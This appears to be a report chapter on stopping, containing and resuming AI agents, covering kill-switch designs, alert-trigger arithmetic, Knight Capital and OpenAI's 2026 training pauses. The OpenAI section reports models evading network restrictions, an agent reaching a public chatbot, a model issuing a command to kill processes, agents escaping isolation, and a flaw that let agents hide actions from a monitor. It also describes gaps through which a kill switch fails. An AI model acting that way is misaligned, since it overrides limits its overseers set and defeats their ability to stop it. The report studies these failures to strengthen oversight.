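### Confirming that an agent has stopped

*AgentStripes* (2026), which grades how mature an organisation's agents are, recognises an emergency stop only if "halting actually stops the ongoing work". Zhu and Wang propose a way to establish this when the work has spread to other systems:

1. The operator retires the agent's current authority in a central record, so that nobody can issue new permissions under it.
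2. Every outside system that could act for the agent, such as a bank or a job queue, installs a "fence" and refuses any later action under the retired authority.
3. Each system reports what it had accepted before its fence went up, and which messages it exchanged with the others.
4. A separate checker confirms that no system is missing and that every message sent has a matching record of what became of it.

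The last step matters because two accurate reports can together lead to a false conclusion. One system may report an empty outbox just before it sends a message, and the other may report an empty inbox just before the message arrives.

The checker returns one of three results: the authority can no longer cause anything, it still can, or the evidence is insufficient. The checker never counts a timeout as success. In Zhu and Wang's tests, an action scheduled before the stop still went through in all three runs without a fence and failed in all four runs with one. The tests were small and didn't involve real outside providers. If a provider offers no fence, expiry date or reliable way to ask about pending work, the checker can only return "insufficient". Many ordinary banks and email services may offer none of these.

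The insurer could manage a simpler version. Before killing a payment agent, staff would list its sub-agents, scheduled jobs and pending transfers, cancel each one, and check the bank's own list the next morning. They should also rehearse the procedure on a test agent with a transfer pending, because a rehearsal on an idle agent would pass even if the stop missed everything in the table.

### MuleSoft's kill switch

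MuleSoft documents a complete design for stopping agents at the gateway, where they reach their language models through "model proxies". The operator applies a detection policy and a kill-switch policy to each proxy separately, so an agent keeps access to any proxy the operator missed. The feature works only on gateways that customers manage themselves.

Each agent presents a signed token containing facts about its identity, and the Agent Identity Selector setting determines which of these facts a policy reads. The setting must be the same in the detection policy and the kill-switch policy. Suppose the insurer's detection policy reads the agent's name, while its kill-switch policy reads the email address of the employee for whom the agent is acting. The detection policy flags "pay-03" and staff quarantine that name, but the kill-switch policy compares it with the employee's address, finds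 no match and lets the request through. The comparison is exact, so one wrong character in a name that staff type by hand would have the same effect.

The detection policy can flag leaks of personal data, attempts to gain extra privileges, planted instructions, or anything the operator describes in a custom rule. With no rules, it forwards every request and detects nothing. By default, it waits an hour before repeating an alert about the same agent and problem, so an agent that leaked a file every minute might produce only one alert in that hour.

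A person opens the flagged agent, reads its history, and either quarantines it or clears the flags. No agent is quarantined automatically. To undo a quarantine, someone selects "Restore Model Access" and confirms. The audit log records who quarantined or reactivated an agent.

MuleSoft's quarantine cuts an agent off from its model, which usually prevents it from choosing a next step. MuleSoft says this "stops the agent from acting", but the process still exists, its other credentials still work, and a tool call that the model requested a second earlier may still go ahead. A sub-agent with its own name in its token keeps its access, as does an agent that can reach a model by another route. Under the insurer's definitions, this is a pause at one place, despite the names "quarantine" and "kill switch". It is still useful because it is quick and staff can easily undo it after a false alarm.

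### MI9's graded containment

Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *MI9*, argue that an abrupt stop can itself do harm. Their example is a trading agent killed halfway through a series of trades, which may leave its bank exposed to losses that the remaining trades would have offset. MI9, a control framework from the model risk team at Barclays, instead has four levels of containment:

- Monitoring: the agent keeps working, but the operator collects more data and a person checks high-risk decisions.
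- Planning intervention: the agent finishes its current task but cannot start a new plan or change its goals until someone has reviewed it.
- Tool restriction: the agent loses some tools or gets safer versions, such as read-only access to a database.
- Execution isolation: the agent moves to a controlled environment where its tool calls return realistic but fake results.

MI9 chooses a containment level based on the type of violation and the agent's risk rating, and terminates an agent only in an emergency. If it restricts an agent's tools, it may also restrict those of the agent's sub-agents, which could otherwise act on the agent's behalf. The second level lets an agent finish its current task before stopping, which is a weakness because that task may be the harmful one. At the insurer, for example, an agent could finish paying a fraudster before it stops.

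Wang and colleagues compared MI9 with two existing tools, OpenTelemetry and LangSmith, each paired with a policy engine called Open Policy Agent. They used 1,033 invented scenarios, mostly from pharmaceuticals, finance and chip manufacturing, and 362 of them contained no attack.

| Measure | MI9 | OpenTelemetry | LangSmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations detected | 99.8% | 94.0% | 68.5% |
| Violations preceded by a warning | 67.2% | 34.1% | 10.7% |
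| Attempted violations blocked | 57.8% | 11.6% | 2.0% |

MI9 detected nearly every violation but blocked only 58% of attempts, so a high detection rate is a poor guide to how much harm a system prevents. The comparison with the other two systems also favours MI9, because only MI9 used records of events such as an agent changing its goal or reading its memory. The results may therefore reflect these extra records more than MI9's rules.

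In the evaluation, one language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote the scenarios, another, Gemini 2.5 Pro, generated logs of how the systems responded, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored those logs. The share of attempts blocked therefore appears to measure a model's description of what MI9 would do, rather than whether MI9 stopped a running agent. Such a test could not reveal the failures Khan found, in which a framework reports that it stopped an action but the action happens anyway.

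Simulated scenarios are useful because they include rare failures that an operator might wait years to see, test every system on the same cases, and can expose a rule that misses an obvious sequence of steps. But they cannot show how often violations occur in a real fleet or how many of those a system would catch. The near-perfect detection rate also suggests that the violations in these scenarios were easy to recognise.

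The evaluation does not test MI9's main argument for graded containment. Wang and colleagues did not measure whether agents completed their tasks, and they do not report results separately for each level. Supporting the argument would require stopping real agents mid-task, some gradually and some abruptly, and comparing the damage and the work lost.

### Letting an agent work again

Lawmakers have given resumption little attention. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven included a binding requirement that a system can be stopped, and none fully specified what an operator must preserve or when it may resume.

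Perez's best example of an orderly return concerns a model rather than a single agent. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages. A method of bypassing its safeguards had prompted the order, and Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked this method before making Fable 5 available worldwide again on 1 July. The return therefore followed a repair to the fault that had led to the stop, though Anthropic disputed that the fault justified the stop.

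The insurer could apply the same principle to pay-03, which it paused after one bad verdict. Suppose the verdict concerned a £4,000 transfer to an account number the agent took from an email instead of the claim file.

Staff should first copy the evidence to a place that no agent can change. They need the trace, the agent's memory, its unfinished work, the exact versions of its model, instructions and tools, and the bank's record of the transfer. They should do this before they restart or kill anything, because ending a process erases whatever it held only in working memory.

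Then they need to find the cause. If the email contained planted instructions, a similar email could also mislead the other nine payment agents, since they share pay-03's configuration. Pausing pay-03 alone would leave 90% of the insurer's payment capacity vulnerable. The insurer could restrict all ten agents to paying account numbers already on file while it investigates, which would delay only some payments.

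The repair should fix the weakness that allowed the error as well as the error itself. A payment tool that accepts only the account number in the claim file would enforce the rule, whereas an added instruction to ignore account numbers in emails would only nudge agents to follow it. Staff should also delete the email from pay-03's memory. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that saved instructions, shared memory and altered settings can keep affecting other agents after the original run has ended, so the insurer needs to search those too. Pay-03 should also get new credentials. NVIDIA's OpenShell software, which runs agents in isolated environments, issues them automatically at every restart, according to *Law at the Speed of AI*.

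Resuming an agent can repeat actions it took before the pause. Khan found that both the Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph restart an interrupted step from its beginning, so any action taken earlier in that step happens twice. Three other frameworks avoided this by keeping the completed work. If pay-03 had made a payment and then stopped for approval within the same step, resuming it could send the money again. The insurer can prevent this by giving each payment a unique number and having the gateway reject repeats.

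After an agent returns from MI9's isolation, its memory might contain payments that it made only to a fake bank, and it could treat the claims behind those payments as settled. Staff would have to restore its memory to its state before the isolation.

Pay-03 should resume work with limits. If it makes ten payments a day, the insurer could cap each at £500 and have a person check the first 30, which would take three days. Even if all 30 are correct, the rule of three only puts the error rate below about 10%, which is weak evidence that the repair worked. The cap and the checks protect the insurer in the meantime. Staff should also send pay-03 test emails with planted account numbers, because the attack may not recur in ordinary work for months.

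Resuming after a false alarm should be quicker. *Distributional AGI Safety* recommends safe ways to resume an activity when an investigation finds that the interruption was unwarranted. If the account number in the email turned out to be correct and properly confirmed, the insurer would have nothing to repair in pay-03 and could resume it from the saved point. The insurer should still correct the monitor, because repeated false alarms may make staff reluctant to pause agents.

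### Can anyone foresee the trigger, or return to a safe state?

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, doubt that kill switches and rollbacks will work well for agents. If certain events trigger a kill switch, someone must specify them in advance, which will often be impossible for an agent in a novel situation. A rollback needs a clearly defined safe state to return to, and there may be none after an irreversible action.

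Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires designers to let people interrupt high-risk systems with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings the system "to a halt in a safe state". Gardhouse and colleagues object that this requirement assumes people can understand an agent's behaviour in real time, and that halting or reversing its actions is technically feasible.

The objection about triggers applies most strongly to automatic kills based on a list of known dangers. An operator can instead limit a quantity that should stay small whatever the agent is doing. Cohorte AI suggests killing an agent that spends more than $5 a minute. Similarly, a count of messages between supposedly isolated agents would have given OpenAI an early alarm without anyone predicting an attack on Hugging Face. The gateway can also refuse any type of action that nobody has approved, which blocks unforeseen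 actions by default. A person can also stop an agent for a reason no rule covers, if someone notices in time and there is a working way to stop the agent.

That last condition often fails. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents of harm involving AI. Of the 1,213 that remained after screening, about 80% involved no stop. In most of the agent cases where a stop had been possible but absent, the technical means were missing. The figures are rough because they rest on a model's judgements about what could have happened, but they suggest that building a reliable stop is at least as urgent as predicting when to use it.

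The problem of rollback also has partial solutions. An operator can compensate for an action that it cannot reverse, for example by recovering a mistaken payment or correcting a letter. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* treats rollback as this kind of compensation. Microsoft's draft requires its software to compensate for completed steps in reverse order when a later step fails. It also requires an agent to be more trusted before it takes an irreversible action than before it takes a reversible one.

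A safe state also doesn't have to be an earlier one. The insurer could define it as a state in which no payment agent is running, people handle urgent claims, and every transfer has gone through or been cancelled. Reaching it may take several steps in the right order, as with Wang and colleagues' trading agent. The insurer can plan and rehearse these steps.

These replies do not cover every harm. If the insurer holds every payment to a new account for an hour, a stop within that hour can prevent the loss. But nobody can recall a medical record from a stranger who has read it, so the insurer has to prevent the disclosure through permissions and approvals. The objection about triggers also still largely holds when every step is permitted. If claims agents sent older customers for fraud review more than twice as often as younger ones, the insurer could pause all 40 agents at once, but only after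 someone had thought to compare the two groups.

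## Who or what decides to stop an agent

An operator can let either an automatic trigger or a staff member decide when to stop an agent. A trigger acts within seconds, but it responds only to conditions its author foresaw. A person can read the trace and weigh the harm of stopping against the harm of continuing, but only after opening the alert.

### Pausing after three alerts in a row

Suppose the insurer pauses any agent that receives three alerts in a row. The rule seems cautious, because a single false alarm cannot stop anyone's work. If the monitor wrongly flags 1% of acceptable actions and its errors are independent, the chance that any three consecutive checks are all false alarms is one in a million:

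0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

At 100,000 checks a day, the rule would wrongly pause about one agent every ten days.

However, false alarms often occur in clusters. A monitor that misreads an unusual form may flag every step an agent takes with it. Mnemom's integrity check also gives the second model the results of recent checks on the same agent, so one mistaken alert could make the next more likely.

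Suppose each false alarm makes the next check on that agent 50% likely to raise another, while the overall rate stays at 1%. The fleet still has about 1,000 false alarms a day, but they now come in about 500 runs that average two alerts each. A quarter of these runs reach a third alert (0.5 × 0.5), so the rule wrongly pauses an agent about 125 times a day. If staff spend five minutes reviewing each pause, one day's pauses take them more than ten hours.

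The insurer's forecast would be off by a factor of more than 1,000 if it knew the false-alarm rate but assumed that errors were independent. It can avoid this by running the rule for a few weeks without letting it pause anything, and counting how often it would have done so.

The rule also misses serious misconduct, because no single act can trigger it, however grave. If pay-03 sends £4,000 to a fraudster and then looks up two claims, it gets one alert and keeps working.

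Even a persistent fault can take hours to trigger it. If the monitor flags a share q of an agent's actions at random, the average number of checks before three alerts in a row is:

1/q + 1/q² + 1/q³

For the payment agent that scored 0.80, q is 0.2 and the result is 155 checks. At one action a minute, the agent would keep running for more than two and a half hours.

Counting alerts over a longer period works better for this kind of fault. The table compares three rules, assuming that staff immediately release any agent that a rule has wrongly paused:

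| Pause an agent after | False pauses a day if errors are independent | False pauses a day if errors cluster | Average time to pause an agent with a fifth of its actions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any alert | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5 minutes |
| Three alerts in a row | 0.1 | 125 | 155 minutes |
| Five alerts in the same clock hour | 0.6 | 45 | About 30 minutes |

Only the first rule can respond to a single grave act, and it would stop work all day. The insurer therefore needs a separate trigger based on how serious an action is. For example, the insurer could immediately pause a payment agent if the account number it pays differs from the one in the claim file. This exact comparison would rarely cause a false pause if the files are correct. But a trigger for privacy breaches would depend on a model's judgement and bring back the false pauses.

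### What a delay costs

The insurer's payment agents normally pay about ten claims each a day. Suppose a faulty update makes all ten agents send money to a wrong account every minute. The monitor flags their first payments after one minute and their second after two. The loss then depends on who acts on the alerts:

| Who decides | When the agents stop | Wrong payments | Total at £4,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
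| A rule that pauses an agent after two alerts in a row | 2 minutes | 20 | £80,000 |
| A person who starts at the second alert and takes ten minutes | 12 minutes | 120 | £480,000 |
| A person who opens the first alerts half an hour after they arrive and takes ten minutes | 41 minutes | 410 | £1.64 million |

The late start accounts for 290 of the 410 payments in the last case. Before asking reviewers to read faster, a manager who wants to limit losses should therefore make sure someone opens alerts promptly.

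An automatic rule prevents 100 more payments, worth £400,000, than even a prompt reviewer would. But it also interrupts some work by mistake. The payment agents have about 50 false alarms a day, so if errors cluster as before, the two-alert rule wrongly pauses an agent about 12.5 times a day. If each false pause costs £50 in staff time and late payments, the rule costs £625 a day. It pays for itself if a fault like this one happens at least once every 640 days, assuming the insurer recovers none of the money.

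The same rule would suit the customer agents much less well. It would wrongly pause them almost 190 times a day, often mid-conversation, and their mistakes don't usually cost £4,000 a minute. The insurer should set separate triggers for each kind of work.

It could also count alerts across agents. If the errors are independent, three or more of the ten payment agents will have false alarms in the same minute only about once every 18 days. A rule that pauses all ten when at least three raise alerts in the same minute would almost certainly stop the faulty update after its first minute and ten payments. But the ten agents share a monitor as well as a model. If an update to the monitor made it flag ordinary payments, the rule would halt all payments needlessly.

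A cap on payments would work even if the monitor detected nothing. The ten agents together normally make about 12 payments an hour, so the gateway could block any payment after the thirtieth in an hour until a person lifts the limit. The faulty agents would reach that cap in three minutes.

For payments, the insurer can reasonably let a program impose the pause and have a person lift it, since a claimant who waits an extra hour usually loses little. This division works less well when stopping is dangerous, as when Wang and colleagues' trading agent is halted halfway through a series of trades.

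### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, an American broker, had no working cap of this kind on 1 August 2012, when its automated trading system sent millions of unwanted orders to the market. No AI was involved, but the case is a useful precedent because staff watched the problem develop and did not stop it for 45 minutes. The regulator, the SEC, set out its findings in the order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

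Knight's order router, which ran on eight servers, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In the days before the incident, a technician installed new code on seven of the servers and missed the eighth, which still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the signal that had once switched the old function on. When the market opened, 212 customer orders reached the eighth server and activated the old function. A 2005 change had disconnected the function's count of completed trades, so it kept sending orders for shares that customers had already received.

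The router made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. The firm lost more than $460 million, an average of over $10 million for each minute the router kept trading.

Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the old function, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring tool did not display the limit or raise automatic alarms, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight had not connected the limit to the router. Elsewhere in the company, one trading group had an automatic shutdown for some of its strategies.

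Knight's engineers looked for the cause while the router was still trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This activated the old function on those servers too and made the problem worse. The SEC does not explain why they chose this repair, but it found that nobody at Knight had realised the eighth server still held the old code. The engineers probably chose the repair because they did not know which servers ran which code.

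An operator with a faulty fleet could easily make the same mistake. If the insurer's staff blamed a new set of instructions for the wrong payments, they might restore the old set on all ten agents, even though the fault was in an old payment tool that only the new instructions kept the agents from using. They should stop the payments first and compare the agents' configurations afterwards. Knight's staff had no guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, and the SEC considered such guidance necessary.

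The SEC had adopted its market-access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in 2010. The rule requires brokers with direct market access to have controls that block orders before they go out if they appear erroneous or exceed preset limits. Brokers must also review these controls regularly, and their chief executives must certify them every year. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013).

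Knight had reviewed its controls before the incident and concluded that they satisfied the rule. The review mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. A fleet's value coverage can mislead in the same way if the operator counts only the values it already has checks for.

The precedent applies better to the insurer's payments than to its declared values, because fair treatment, unlike a share order or a payment, has no amount to compare with a limit.

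### Legal duties to monitor and stop

The European Union's AI Act divides the duties for high-risk systems between providers, which develop a system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, which use it. An operator is usually a deployer, but may also be the provider if it built the agent.

- Article 14 requires providers to design systems so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them, the stop duty that Gardhouse and colleagues criticise.
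- Article 26 requires deployers to monitor a system according to the provider's instructions, and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If deployers have reason to believe that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and notify the provider and the authorities without undue delay. They must also keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months.
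- Article 72 requires providers to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on how their systems perform after sale, for as long as the systems are in use.

In 2026, the EU postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

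Even then, these articles might not require the insurer to stop its agents. In insurance, the act lists risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies as high-risk. Agents that answer customers and sort or pay claims probably fall outside that description. The duty to suspend would also fit the faulty payment agents poorly, because sending money to the wrong account does not obviously endanger anyone's health, safety or fundamental rights.

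Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The voluntary framework advises organisations to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, decide when a person must approve an action, test agents before deployment, and monitor them afterwards. It also warns that people who approve an automated system's work may come to trust the system too readily.

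None of these texts specifies how to calculate an integrity score, what score should trigger a stop, what share of declared values an operator must check, or the maximum time between an alert and a stop. An insurer that checked two of its five declared values and let agents run until their scores fell below 80% would break no numerical limit, though a regulator might still find its monitoring inadequate.

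Leaving out such numbers makes sense because a score of 99% means different things from different monitors. The market-access rule avoids this problem by letting each broker choose its own limits but requiring a control that enforces them before an order goes out. Regulators could write a similar rule for agents without first agreeing on a formula for integrity. It could require an operator to set a cap on payments and show that the gateway refuses any payment above it.

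### OpenAI's stops of whole classes of agents

OpenAI went beyond stopping individual agents in 2026. At least three times, it stopped every agent of a certain kind:

| What OpenAI stopped | What led to the stop | What OpenAI required before restarting | When work resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use of a model built for long tasks | The model worked around restrictions | New tests, further training and a monitor that reads whole sessions | Limited use resumed several weeks before 20 July |
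| Some training of its latest models, for two weeks, and its largest planned training run for longer | The Hugging Face attack and early evidence of Astra's hacking ability | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring and more evidence of good behaviour | The largest run restarted on 28 August |
| All training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | An agent in training reached an outside chatbot on 20 September | Confirmation that the gap was closed, and further attempts to break out | 1 October |

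This kind of stop doesn't require anyone to identify which agents are at fault, which makes it useful when many agents share a model. It also halts a lot of harmless work.

#### The long-horizon model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) made the first case public. The company had given some staff access to a model that could work on a problem for very long periods. In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on the company's Slack messaging service. The model instead spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on its internet access, then followed the benchmark's instructions, which were to submit results on the public site GitHub. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

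OpenAI withdrew the model and built tests from the failures it had seen. It also trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that checks the whole session as well as each step. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity.

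That judgement is open to question. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command to end every process it was allowed to end on its machine, and the command did nothing only because it timed out. OpenAI reports no serious circumvention of the safeguards since it restored access, but it doesn't give exact dates or the number of sessions, so it is hard to judge how strong this record is.

The new monitor can pause a session, and the user then decides whether the model may continue. The user knows the task best but also wants it finished, and may approve a violation that helps complete it. OpenAI kept a similar arrangement when it prepared Astra for release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), people using ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may be asked to review a paused action, while a task running through the company's API stops. Stopping the task is safer for unattended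 agents, but it means that every false alarm ends a task.

#### The August pause and the 30-minute rule

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the workloads one at a time. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding desired results) for the latest models the company meant to release. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

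OpenAI also introduced a rule for pausing agents' activity. When its monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. These teams decide whether to pause the activity, and are expected to do so unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, before this rule, on-call staff had known about the agents' message board and advised that the test could continue.

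OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting a concern, which is too slow for some kinds of work. Up to an hour could pass before anyone stops the activity, and in that time the insurer's ten faulty payment agents would make 600 payments. The monitoring also uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it watches.

#### The September pause

In the September incident, an agent in a training run was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and used it to question a public chatbot. The monitoring raised an alert. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, and staff were unsure whether it should have. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI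 models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

Detection therefore worked, but the stop failed. If the alert fell under the 30-minute rule, staff took about five times as long as the rule allowed. Operators can reduce this risk by regularly testing their automatic stops and telling reviewers to stop the agent themselves if an automatic stop fails.

OpenAI permanently ended the affected run and then extended the pause to all other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models. It explained that its safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Once the first assumption proved false, every other run that relied on it was in doubt, which is a sound reason to stop the whole class of runs.

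Accounts differed on what triggered the pause. The headline of KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* linked it to agents' unexpected behaviour on government websites, which OpenAI had disclosed hours earlier. OpenAI's report linked it to the chatbot incident. Both explanations could be true, but they call for different fixes. OpenAI's conditions for restarting concerned the network gap.

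OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI needed to balance this against unauthorised behaviour.

### Who judges whether it is safe to restart

Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began by OpenAI's count, but the company did not announce this until 23 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that agents broke out of their isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws they found, tightened its network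 restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It said that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out a route that agents could exploit undetected with more effort.

The tests give some reason for confidence, because they targeted the assumption that had failed and led to repairs. But OpenAI set the conditions for restarting and decided that it had met them. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities from a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but neither had verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier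 AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

OpenAI also has a commercial interest in restarting quickly. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after shelving the previous version and days before its rival Anthropic was due to list its shares (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). This is a reason to want someone else to check the conditions for restarting, though it does not show that OpenAI restarted too early. The insurer has the same conflict of interest on a small scale, and could require a manager who is not responsible for payment targets to approve the return of a payment agent.

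OpenAI expects to need more pauses as its models improve, according to NTB's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*. By late November neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had announced a general halt. Exame reported in *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) that employees told Axios the companies were debating whether to keep some future models in-house or stop training more advanced ones.

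On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in the first stage of training for the company's next flagship model. He said no incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if its security work had not progressed enough by January. Smaller research runs continued. Hours later, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far AI systems should surpass human intelligence.

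Amodei also argued that voluntary measures were not enough. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that he wants US law to require tests by government agencies or licensed independent organisations, and to let a regulator block the release of a model that proves too dangerous. He wants companies to assess risks before each new round of training and before using a model internally. Those assessments would cover the stages at which OpenAI's 2026 incidents began. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test, and the agent that reached the chatbot was still in training.
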